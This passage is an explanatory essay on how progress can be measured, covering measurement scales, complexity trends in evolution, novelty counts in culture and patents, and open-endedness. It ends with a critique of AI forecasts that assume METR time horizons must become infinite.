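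If the rankings are inconsistent, a series of improvements can end where it began. Suppose a company judges its bicycles on speed, comfort and price, and prefers whichever of two models is better on at least two of the three.

| Model | Speed | Comfort | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Second | Worst |
| B | Second | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Second |

Suppose a company sells bicycle C and counts a new model as an improvement if it is better on at least two of speed, comfort and price. B is faster and cheaper than C, so the company replaces C with B. A is faster and more comfortable than B, so it replaces B with A. But C is more comfortable and cheaper than A, so the third improvement brings back the original bicycle. The company could avoid this circle by scoring each model on all three qualities and adding up the scores, but it would have to decide how much comfort is worth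 a given amount of speed. If it can't decide, it can still be sure that a model better on all three is an improvement.

Someone who judges designs by a consistent standard can still get stuck before reaching the best one. If five designs in a row, each one small change away from the next, score 3, 5, 4, 2 and 9, an inventor who starts with the first and accepts only improvements will stop at the second. To reach the fifth, the inventor has to work through two designs that are worse than the second.

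Astronomy may have passed through a valley of this kind. Laudan argues that sixteenth-century evidence did not yet justify accepting Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that it was more reasonable to accept Ptolemy's or Tycho Brahe's Earth-centred system. He distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Astronomers could work on Copernicus's theory because it looked promising, while admitting that it was not yet the best available.

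To leave a local peak, people need some reason to think a higher one exists, but they don't need to know which is the highest. A goal can be very useful here because it helps people choose which valley to cross. An inventor who knew that the fifth design was good would head straight for it, while one who didn't might search in the wrong direction or give up. This is the best argument for having a destination in mind, but it concerns how to search, not how to measure progress. Anyone who had tried both designs could still tell that 9 is better than 5.

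### What a scale needs

A ranking can show that things have improved, but showing that they are improving faster requires numbers whose differences can be compared. In the standard account, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorts scales into four types by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. Three of these types matter here.

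| Scale | Example | Permitted changes to a number x | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Which is greater |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | ax + b, with a above zero | Sizes of increases |
| Ratio | Length | ax, with a above zero | Percentages |

His fourth type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the reasoning behind the classification is that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so we should rely only on results that hold in both.

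Acceleration can be measured on an interval scale, which has an arbitrary zero, and doesn't require a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales. If the temperature rises by 2 degrees Celsius in one hour and by 4 in the next, the increases in Fahrenheit are 3.6 and 7.2 degrees, so the second is twice the first on both scales. Percentage increases in temperature are meaningless on these scales because they depend on where zero is placed. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of 100%, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is an increase of 36%.

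Percentage growth requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so anyone who claims that a quantity grows exponentially has to know where its zero is. An index that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 seems to grow by a steady 10%. If the true zero is at 50 on that index, the real amounts are 50, 60 and 71, and growth has slowed from 20% to about 18%.

None of these scales needs a maximum. We can measure length without a greatest possible length. A ratio scale has a fixed zero at the bottom, but people can use the scale even if they never observe that zero. Stevens gives the example of absolute zero, a temperature that may never be produced.

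Statisticians have disputed Stevens's classification for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to decide which statistical methods people may apply. Stevens was less strict than some of his followers, and accepted that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results even though it is strictly improper. But whoever is right about methods, a claim of acceleration is unsupported if it disappears when someone renumbers an ordinal scale without changing the order.

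### How the choice of scale can create acceleration

If the sides of a square garden grow from zero by one metre a year, each side is t metres long after t years, and the area in square metres is x = t².

| Year | Side (m) | Area (m²) | Area added since last year | Growth in area | log(area) | Rise in log(area) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 300% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
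| 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 125% | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 7 | 78% | 2.77 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 9 | 56% | 3.22 | 0.45 |

If a square field has sides t metres long after t years, its area accelerates, because it grows at a rate of 2t, which rises every year. The natural logarithm of the area, 2 log t, grows at a rate of 2/t, which falls every year. The length of the sides grows steadily. The new ground therefore takes more grass seed each year, while the fence always needs another four metres.

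There is no contradiction, because side and area are different quantities, and both have a ratio scale. But a quantity like "the level of technology" has no agreed unit. If one person's index is the square of another's, they can agree about every invention and still disagree about whether technology is accelerating.

Claims about percentage growth depend somewhat less on the choice of scale. If an index grows by a small percentage, its square grows by about twice that percentage, so squaring the index cannot turn a falling growth rate into a rising one. The garden's percentage growth slows down whether we measure its sides or its area. But taking the logarithm of an index or moving its zero point can change whether its percentage growth speeds up or slows down.

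A change of scale can even remove a divergence date. Take the hyperbola that starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year 100, x = 1/(1 − 0.01t), and define a new index

y = 1 − 1/x = 0.01t

If a measure of progress, y, starts at 0 and grows by 0.01 a year, it reaches 1 at year 100. The measure y/(1 − y) puts every year before then in the same order, but it grows without limit as year 100 approaches. It is 9 when y is 0.9 and 99 when y is 0.99. Changing the measure can therefore turn a finite maximum into infinity, or infinity into a finite maximum, without changing the ranking. On an ordinal scale, which records only the ranking, nobody can say which of the two a quantity is heading for. Von Foerster and colleagues did not have this problem with their population forecast, because people come in whole numbers and an infinite population would have meant infinitely many people.

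## How novelty and improvement are counted in an open space

Researchers who study evolution and invention often count things, such as kinds of body part, species, songs and combinations of technologies, to avoid the problem of choosing a scale. But someone still has to decide what qualifies as new, and a higher count may not mean improvement.

### A space of designs with no summit

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) argues that organisms and human inventions belong to a single Design Space. He thinks this space has no single highest point and no evenly spaced steps, so there is no scale for comparing the amount of design work in two distant branches. For example, eyes evolved many times, and eyes that look and work alike may have taken very different amounts of design work. An animal without eyes isn't worse on any absolute scale, because its ancestors never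 faced the problem that eyes solve. Dennett also asks whether it is progress when a car becomes so complex that its owner has to take an extra job to pay a mechanic.

Design Space still involves standards, because people can't list alternative designs without some idea of what the designs are for. The symbol § would work as well as the numeral 5, but we recognise it as an alternative only because we know what numerals do.

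When two independent searches reach the same design, that is evidence the design is good, even without an overall scale for measuring designs. In a huge space, the searches would almost never converge by chance, so there is probably a good reason they did. For example, Dennett would expect intelligent aliens to share our arithmetic because it is correct, but to write it with different numerals, since ours are arbitrary.

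### Complexity can rise without a drive towards it

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than the first ones. In a 1994 article in Scientific American, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained this increase without assuming that evolution tends towards complexity. Life began beside a "left wall", the simplest form that can survive. Descendants could not become much simpler, so variation produced a few that were more complex, while bacteria remained the most common form of life. Gould adds in *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995) that much of evolution leads to simpler bodies.

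Gould's *Full House* compares the evolution of complex life to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. As Clean Language's *Has biological progress had too much to drink* summarises the argument, life becomes more complex because, like the drunk, it has nowhere else to go.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose 1,024 species start at level 0, the lowest possible complexity. In each period, half the species at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 0, where the other half stay.

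| Period | Species at level 0 | Average level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 384 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 252 | 2.1 | 10 |

The average and the maximum both rise, although level 0 is still the most common after ten periods. In the long run the average grows roughly with the square root of time, so this kind of undirected spread slows instead of accelerating.

The biologist Daniel McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, calls such a trend *passive*. In a *driven* trend, increases in complexity outnumber decreases throughout the group. One way to tell the two apart is to follow the group's simplest members. If they become more complex as the group diversifies, the trend is probably driven. If they don't, the trend could be either, because some species can stay simple when the drive is weak.

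A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants. Far from the wall, a passive trend should produce about as many decreases as increases. McShea also proposed looking at a subgroup far from the wall. A passive trend should leave its species spread evenly around their average, while a drive that skews the whole group should skew the subgroup too.

The fossil evidence is mixed. The simplest vertebrate backbones stayed about as simple as those of fish, and comparisons of ancestors with descendants found no bias, which suggests a passive trend. Among arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, even the species with the fewest types of limb gained more types for a time, which suggests a driven trend. McShea recommended "an emphatic agnosticism" about a general trend in animal complexity because he judged that biologists had studied too few groups to accept or reject one.

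Looking only at survivors can also create a false trend. Horses changed little in size for the first 35 million years of their 55-million-year history. After that, some lineages grew and others shrank. If only a dwarf lineage had survived, few people would think horses tend to get bigger. Comparing a stone axe with a jet engine can mislead in the same way. The comparison does not show that technology in general tends to become more complex, because people still use simple tools such as hammers and nails, and the simplest tools have not become more complex.

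McShea measures complexity by the number of different kinds of parts or interactions, whatever they do, so a wrecked car is complex in the same way as a working one. He chose this definition because biologists often don't know which parts of an organism have a function. It makes complexity countable, but you can't tell from the count whether a change is an improvement or a breakdown.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

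Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, who study artificial life, developed statistics meant to count only the novelties that natural selection favours. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a version for simulated species.

1. Record the population of each species at every time step. This is its activity.
2. Run a *neutral shadow model*, a copy of the simulation with natural selection switched off, and subtract the activity that occurs there.
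3. Add up what remains over the lifetime of each species.
4. Average the totals over all species to get the *mean cumulative evolutionary activity*.

Suppose a species has 10, 20 and 40 members over three steps, while species in the shadow model always have 10. The differences are 0, 10 and 30, so the species' total is 40. A second species appears in the second step with 12 members and has 20 in the third, so its differences are 2 and 10 and its total is 12. The mean of the two totals is 26. Another statistic, *new evolutionary activity*, covers only recent arrivals, so a system can't score well on it just because its old species persist.

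Bedau used these statistics to sort systems into four classes. In class 4, the most open-ended, new activity keeps appearing and cumulative activity grows without limit. The fossil record since the Cambrian period, when animals diversified, falls clearly into class 4, but two early simulations, Echo and Tierra, do not. In Tierra, self-copying programs competed for space on a virtual computer. Some became parasites and others became immune to them, but the system eventually produced little that was new.

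A simulated world called Geb passed the test, although its creatures were far less diverse and complex than life on Earth. Passing therefore shows that adaptive novelty continues, but doesn't measure how much diversity or complexity it produces. The fossil result also depends on an assumption about the shadow model, since nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls Bedau's classification the best test available, but points out that it does not distinguish novelties that build on earlier ones from those that merely recombine or replace them. If each year's popular hat style were replaced by an unrelated one, new activity could continue without hats ever getting better.

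According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), no artificial-life model had matched the open-endedness of biology. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Researchers also do not fully agree on what open-ended evolution is, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025).

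### Heaps' law and the rate of novelty

Human culture has no shadow model either, so Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, used a simpler count. They took long sequences of words, songs, edits and tags, and asked how many different items had appeared among the first N. In each case the number D roughly followed *Heaps' law*:

D = a × N^β

where a and β are constants. The last column below follows from β.

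| Sequence | What counts as new | β | Growth in D when N doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 37% |
| Last.fm, artists | An artist new to the listener | 0.56 | 47% |
| Last.fm, songs | A song new to the listener | 0.68 | 60% |
| Wikipedia | A page new to the contributor | 0.77 | 71% |
| del.icio.us, a bookmarking site | A tag new to the site or the user | 0.78 | 72% |

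Because β is below 1 in every case, new items keep appearing but become rarer. If a = 1 and β = 0.5, the first 100 items include 10 different ones, and the first 10,000 include 100. The number of different items has no upper limit, but the chance that the next item is new falls from 5% after 100 items to 0.5% after 10,000.

Tria and colleagues explain the law with an urn of coloured balls that represents the adjacent possible. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and returns it with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each in a brand new colour. After t draws that have produced D different colours, the urn contains roughly νD balls in colours that nobody has drawn. When ν is smaller than ρ, the total number of balls is eventually close to ρt. The chance of drawing a new colour is therefore

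dD/dt = νD/(ρt)

and the solution is Heaps' law with β = ν/ρ. If ν = 4 and ρ = 8, β is 0.5. If ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to the number of draws, but no faster. The TAP equation, which also describes an expanding adjacent possible, explodes because it tries every combination at once. In the urn model, people draw one ball at a time however many there are.

Heaps' law describes how novelty grows with the number of draws, not with time. If β is 0.5 and people play 4% more songs each year, the number of different songs they have heard grows by about 2% a year. Novelty can therefore grow exponentially even as each play becomes less likely to be a new song.

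Heaps' law alone does not show that the space is expanding. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion into the adjacent possible* (2018) concludes that exploring a fixed space, however large, can't account for the data, but it bases this on an urn model that contains every colour from the start. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that random draws from a fixed list also follow Heaps' law if the popularity of its items falls off in the right way.

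The better evidence is that songs by the same writer were bunched more closely in the original sequence than after the researchers shuffled it, which suggests that one discovery led to another. However, a listener working through an old catalogue would produce the same bunches. Most of these novelties were new to a person but not to the world, so we can learn more from the data about how people explore than about how fast culture produces new possibilities.

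### New combinations in US patents

Patents come closer to measuring what is new to the world. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used the patent office's technology codes to study US patents from 1790 to 2010. It counted how many codes, and how many different combinations of codes, had appeared by each date.

Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially at similar rates. The growth of codes then slowed sharply, but combinations continued to grow at about the same rate as patents. Over almost two centuries, about 60% of new patents introduced a combination that had not appeared before. Unlike the songs and words, new combinations did not become rarer as the total rose. Inventors also came to rely more on combining technologies. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with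 about 12% by the end of the period.

The slowdown in codes may be partly an artefact. When the patent office creates a code, examiners also assign it to older patents that used the same technology. A code created in 1950 can therefore enter the data at a much earlier date, and some recent technologies may not have codes yet. Both effects make the growth of technologies look slower in recent decades than it was.

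Even if no new codes appeared, inventors would have plenty of combinations left. The US patent office had about 161,000 codes, which form about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion sets of three, whereas US patents up to 2010 numbered only in the millions. But a finite list of codes has finitely many combinations, so this result supports a very large space, not an endless one. Many combinations are also useless, such as the toothbrush that makes espresso, an example from Youn and colleagues.

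The 60% figure held steady, but the breadth of the combinations changed. Youn and colleagues call a combination *narrow* if all its codes come from just one of the office's 474 technology classes. About half were narrow before 1930. That share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War and was back to about half by the end of the period.

An invention enters the data only if US patent examiners find it new, useful and not obvious. Each new combination of patent codes then adds one to the count, however useful the invention is. A refinement with the same codes as an earlier patent adds nothing, even if it would make a light bulb last ten times as long.

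### Open-endedness as judged by an observer

The counts described so far depend on someone sorting things into species, songs or codes. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of open-endedness that works for any sequence of outputs, such as scientific papers or aircraft designs. A system is open-ended for a particular observer if its outputs are novel and learnable to that observer.

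Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The outputs are novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ after T with

L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

In other words, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. They are learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T)

so that seeing more outputs always improves the prediction. The simple formula L = T − t meets both conditions. An observer who has seen ten outputs predicts the 20th with an error of 10 and the 30th with an error of 20. After five more outputs, the error for the 20th falls to 5.

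A television showing random noise isn't open-ended, because once viewers have learned how the noise varies, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, viewers keep being surprised, but earlier channels don't help them predict later ones.

The definition does not require a final output or unlimited growth in novelty. If the prediction error is L = 1 − 1/2^(T − t), each later output is harder to predict than the one before, so a system can be open-ended by this definition even though the error never reaches 1.

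Observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended. During training, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from, so it was open-ended for them. It would not be open-ended for someone who already knew the perfect strategy, who would never find its play novel, or for an average player, who would eventually be unable to learn from it.

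Whether a system seems open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. AdA, an AI agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, seemed open-ended for about a month before its novelty began to level off.

Hughes and colleagues reintroduce a standard through the measure of error, because the observer chooses which features of an output to predict. They treat this choice as what makes an output interesting. For example, a student who follows another laboratory's papers will try to predict its methods and ignore its fonts. One who cared only about fonts could see nothing novel even as the laboratory made great discoveries.

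Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition is objective once the observer is fixed, because anyone can test that observer's predictions. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree. This would settle which systems are open-ended, but not whether their outputs are good. A series of increasingly destructive computer viruses, for example, could be both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues recognise this problem, and think no one has yet found a way to steer an open-ended system towards useful results while keeping it open-ended.

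### Searching for novelty instead of a goal

Novelty can guide a search as well as measure one. In experiments published in 2011, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. Another, called *novelty search*, rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished. It scored each robot by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier robots:

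novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k

where d₁ to d_k measure how far apart the finishing points are. A third version selected robots at random.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

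In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average to find a solution, compared with 56,334 for the version that rewarded closeness to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, so robots that entered them scored well on closeness, even though reaching the exit required first moving further away from it. Novelty search didn't get stuck there because it stopped rewarding a dead end once robots had visited it. Distance to a goal can therefore be a poor measure of progress towards it, even when everyone agrees on where the goal is.

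Novelty search did badly once the robots could leave the maze, because they could finish in endless new places outside it without learning anything about its corridors. The outer walls had kept novelty relevant to the task. Lehman and Stanley had also decided to count two robots as different only if they finished in different places. Although the search itself didn't use the goal, they judged its success by whether a robot reached the exit.

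Recent AI systems that improve their own code combine novelty with performance. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) takes part of its name from a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The newer system tests changes instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects some as parents and has them modify their own code. The archive lets a mediocre agent become the ancestor of a much better one. But the system still relies on a fixed score, because it tests agents on coding benchmarks and favours high scorers as parents. It also can't change its rules for maintaining the archive or choosing parents.

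Its successors relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by its whole line of descendants, so an agent gets credit for leading to good ones. The descendants' own results still come from benchmarks. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. Its developers still support their claim of improvement with performance gains in several fields.

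The Flow-Lenia project comes closer to pure novelty search. Its program searches for artificial worlds that behave differently from those it has already found. The researchers chose the measures of difference, which include evolutionary activity, but set no task for the program to complete.

### More new things without better ones

Suppose battery researchers test 1,000 new chemistries this year and 2,000 next year, and none stores more energy than today's best battery. The number of new chemistries per year has doubled, but the best battery has not improved. In another year, a single refinement to an existing chemistry might double the energy it stores without adding to the count of new chemistries.

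A battery can be new, surprising and different from everything before it and still be worse, so a count of novelties can't replace a standard such as energy per kilogram. Accelerating novelty isn't evidence of accelerating improvement if improvements become too rare or too small, as they can in Jones's model of recipes.

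## AI forecasts that assume time horizons must become infinite

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete. Unlike a count of new designs, it can measure improvement, at least in software. Its percentage growth is also meaningful, because it is measured in hours from a true zero. The AI Futures Project has based forecasts on it, and these depend partly on the forecasters' argument that AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon must become infinite and growth must therefore speed up.

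The argument first supported *AI 2027*, a scenario that the project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years for this, although their median dates were later.

### From outperforming people to an infinite horizon

Lifland explains the reasoning to the podcast host Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. It has six steps.

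1. AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length.
2. An AI that is better than people at every length has an infinite time horizon.
3. AI will reach that point with a finite amount of effective compute.
4. If every doubling of the horizon took the same multiplication of effective compute, the horizon would be finite at every finite amount.
5. Horizons must therefore grow faster than this at some stage.
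6. The change is unlikely to come all at once, so growth should become superexponential well before the horizon is infinite.

The first step sets a target but gives no date for reaching it. The second relies on METR measuring tasks by how long people take to finish them, not by their absolute difficulty. An infinite horizon would only mean that no task people can finish is too long for the AI, not that the AI is all-powerful.

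Lifland supports the second step with a thought experiment in which a company runs its human coders at 100 times their normal speed. A sped-up coder could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary coder needs for one. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A sped-up coder who can tell which attempt worked would therefore pass an 80% success threshold on tasks of any length, provided the chance per attempt never falls much below 2%. If that chance keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon is finite.

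The third step follows if AI ever reaches the target, and the next two are arithmetic. No finite number of doublings turns a finite horizon into an infinite one, so unless the horizon jumps, infinitely many doublings must fit into a finite amount of effective compute. METR's researchers made a similar point when they introduced the measure. The sixth step is a judgement. Lifland thinks it would be "kind of weird" for a steady exponential to turn suddenly into an infinite horizon.

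### Why later doublings might need fewer new skills

Lifland has a separate argument for the sixth step. He thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks would require fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, though both are fivefold increases. Short tasks depend on many unrelated pieces of knowledge, while very long ones depend more on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills does better at many steps of the same project and at many different projects.

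The original forecast estimated that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each jump is roughly six doublings. If every doubling is 10% easier than the one before, the second jump is 0.9^6, or 53%, as hard as the first, which matches the estimate.

The physicist and blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, doubts that long tasks get easier in this way. An amateur who follows tutorials may manage a week-long programming job, but a year-long one may require years of experience. AI also learns from large numbers of examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

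Nobody has measured the difficulty of these jumps well enough to settle the matter. Lifland admits he finds the argument hard to state formally. To choose a rate, he estimated how hard various jumps would be, then checked what rate those estimates implied. They suggested that doublings become substantially easier only when tasks take weeks or months, later than his formula assumes.

This argument doesn't depend on infinity, since superexponential growth need not diverge.

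### What shorter doublings do to the dates

Suppose an AI has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, which is roughly what METR reported in November 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 3.6 months, 3.24 months, 2.92 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into

3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months

The table compares this with other rates, counting 2,000 hours as a work-year.

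| Each doubling is shorter by | Months until one work-year | Months until 100 work-years | Months until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 46 | Never |
| 1% | 22 | 44 | 360 |
| 5% | 20 | 35 | 72 |
| 10% | 17 | 27 | 36 |

The assumption has little effect on the predicted date of a milestone six doublings away, but a large effect on one 13 doublings away, and it affects the divergence date even more. Changing the rate from 10% to 1% delays the predicted arrival of a one-work-year horizon by less than five months, but that of an infinite horizon by 27 years.

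The 10% rule produces a curve that satisfies dx/dt = kx^(1+e), with e about 0.15. The curve therefore reaches infinity in finite time, even though it is much closer to an exponential than von Foerster's population curve is.

The forecasters' actual model measures the difficulty of each doubling of the time horizon by the effective compute it requires instead of the months it takes. If the first doubling requires 0.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute and each later doubling requires 10% less than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after three orders of magnitude. That takes three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and six if a shortage of chips or money halves the pace. It takes less time if AI speeds up the research that makes software more efficient.

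### How far the assumption moved the forecasts

The original model forecast when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, able to do the work of a leading company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project reports that, with every parameter at its median, the date was January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially with effective compute, 20 months earlier than the September 2028 date if they grew exponentially. Progress speeds up in both versions because both include AI's help with research, so a forecaster who rejects the infinite horizon could still expect acceleration.

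The assumption also makes the forecast date depend less on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland guessed ten years, 80 times the month and a half guessed by his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic. Their model started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. Leaving aside AI's help with research, exponential growth would reach Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the gap is less than eight months, because the horizon grows faster and faster as it approaches the date when it becomes infinite.

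In the project's December 2025 model, the milestone was an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth moved the forecast back five years, to 2034. But with a doubling time of about four months, which fitted recent AI systems better, the forecast was 2030, only one year later than the original. Kokotajlo was unsure whether to keep the other parameters fixed, because someone who rejects infinite horizons may also need a different threshold.

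Other assumptions had just as much influence. With superexponential growth in both models, the median parameters gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 in the original model and December 2031 in the new one. About two years of that delay came from giving early AI systems a smaller role in speeding up research, and another year from recognising that software research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour.

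### titotal's objections and the forecasters' reply

As titotal points out, the time the original formula takes to reach an infinite horizon is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks. With the original figures, this is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever horizon the AI starts with. Under this formula, even an AI that could manage only nanosecond-long tasks would have an infinite horizon in under four years.

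The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. Suppose the AI in the earlier example starts at 27 seconds instead of 27 hours. That is almost 12 doublings lower, so by the 10% rule its first doubling should take 12.5 months instead of 3.6, and its horizon becomes infinite after 125 months instead of 36.

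This reply is correct, because a lower starting point delays the divergence of any hyperbola if the growth law stays the same. But the objection shows how much the date depends on two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10%. METR's data provide an estimate of the first, but the forecasters chose the second largely by judgement and originally gave it no range of uncertainty. They later added a range with a median of 8%. Using 8% would move the divergence in the 27-hour example from 36 months to 45.

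titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, which then had only 11 points. Both curves were superexponential, had three adjustable numbers and fitted about equally well. One became infinite before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. A further comparison of six curves put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never, depending on which data points one finds reasons to ignore.

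The forecasters largely agreed, saying they relied on their conceptual arguments and did not regard the recent data as strong evidence for or against superexponential growth. Lifland first assigned 45% to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. He later raised his probability of superexponential growth to about 90%, mainly because he had thought further about the arguments.

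Another of titotal's objections exposed an error. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had slowed research in 2022. The forecasters had estimated that AI sped up research 1.1-fold in 2025 and would speed it up 8.5-fold once a superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between those two points, their code gave a 3.1-fold speed-up instead of the intended 1.9-fold. Correcting this delayed the median arrival date by nine months. Together with other corrections, it moved one version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

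They still disagree about whether such a model is worth using. titotal wants a model to have strong evidence or theory behind it before people use it to make decisions. The forecasters answer that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't make the infinite horizon any more likely.

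### Whether beating people makes the horizon infinite

Filan objects to the second step of the argument because METR's human times come from people who succeeded. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better at the task than people are, but METR's method would give it a horizon of less than an hour because its success rate is below 50%. If the same were true of all longer tasks, the AI would outperform people at every length and still have a finite horizon.

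Lifland agrees that the definition is unintuitive in this respect, though he says few people failed METR's tasks in practice. He would prefer to assume that the person always finishes eventually. He also makes a stronger claim, that AI will one day succeed almost every time at tasks of every length. That would make the horizon infinite on METR's definition too, but AI could be better than people without being that reliable.

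The original forecast had already raised this doubt. In a passage titotal quotes, it says METR grades AI on its absolute success rate, so "it's not clear if infinite time horizons will ever be reached".

Kokotajlo prefers to define an AI's time horizon as the task length above which an employer does better to hire a person. Under this definition, an AI that is better than people at every length has an infinite horizon. METR's data instead describe the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in METR's measure, for which outperforming people at every length does not guarantee an infinite horizon.

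The threshold matters as well. Suppose an AI's success rate at a task of L hours is

f + (1 − f)/(1 + L/30)

where f is its success rate at extremely long tasks. The table shows what happens to two time horizons as f rises.

| Success rate at extremely long tasks (f) | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 60 | 10.9 |
| 40% | 150 | 15 |
| 49% | 1,500 | 19.4 |
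| 50% | Infinite | 20 |

When f rises by one percentage point, the 50% horizon goes from 1,500 hours to infinity, but the AI still fails at half of all very long tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 20 hours. A horizon can therefore become infinite without a large gain in ability, because of the threshold the measurer chose.

The same example also supports Lifland's view. If f rises steadily, the 50% horizon follows a hyperbola, so a smooth improvement in reliability can produce the superexponential growth he expects. Lifland similarly expects AI's success rate to fall less and less steeply with task length, until it stays above the threshold at every length. He says this doesn't seem to be happening yet.

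### Whether the final value determines the path

Even if time horizons do become infinite, that alone doesn't determine the path they take. All three paths below start at 27 hours and take 3.6 months to double for the first time.

| Path | Months until one work-year | Months until 100 work-years | Months until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 17 | 27 | 36 |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months until month 36, when the horizon jumps to infinity | 22 | 36 | 36 |
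| Doublings take 3.6 months, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of that, and so on | 9 | 11 | Never |

The first two paths become infinite on the same date, but the second is exactly exponential until then. The third never becomes infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, yet it reaches both milestones much sooner than the others. A forecast can therefore be fast without an infinite horizon, and a path that becomes infinite need not accelerate early.

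The sudden jump could happen in practice. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* suggests that most long software projects may be a series of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, AI agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the parts. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 80 in less than six months.

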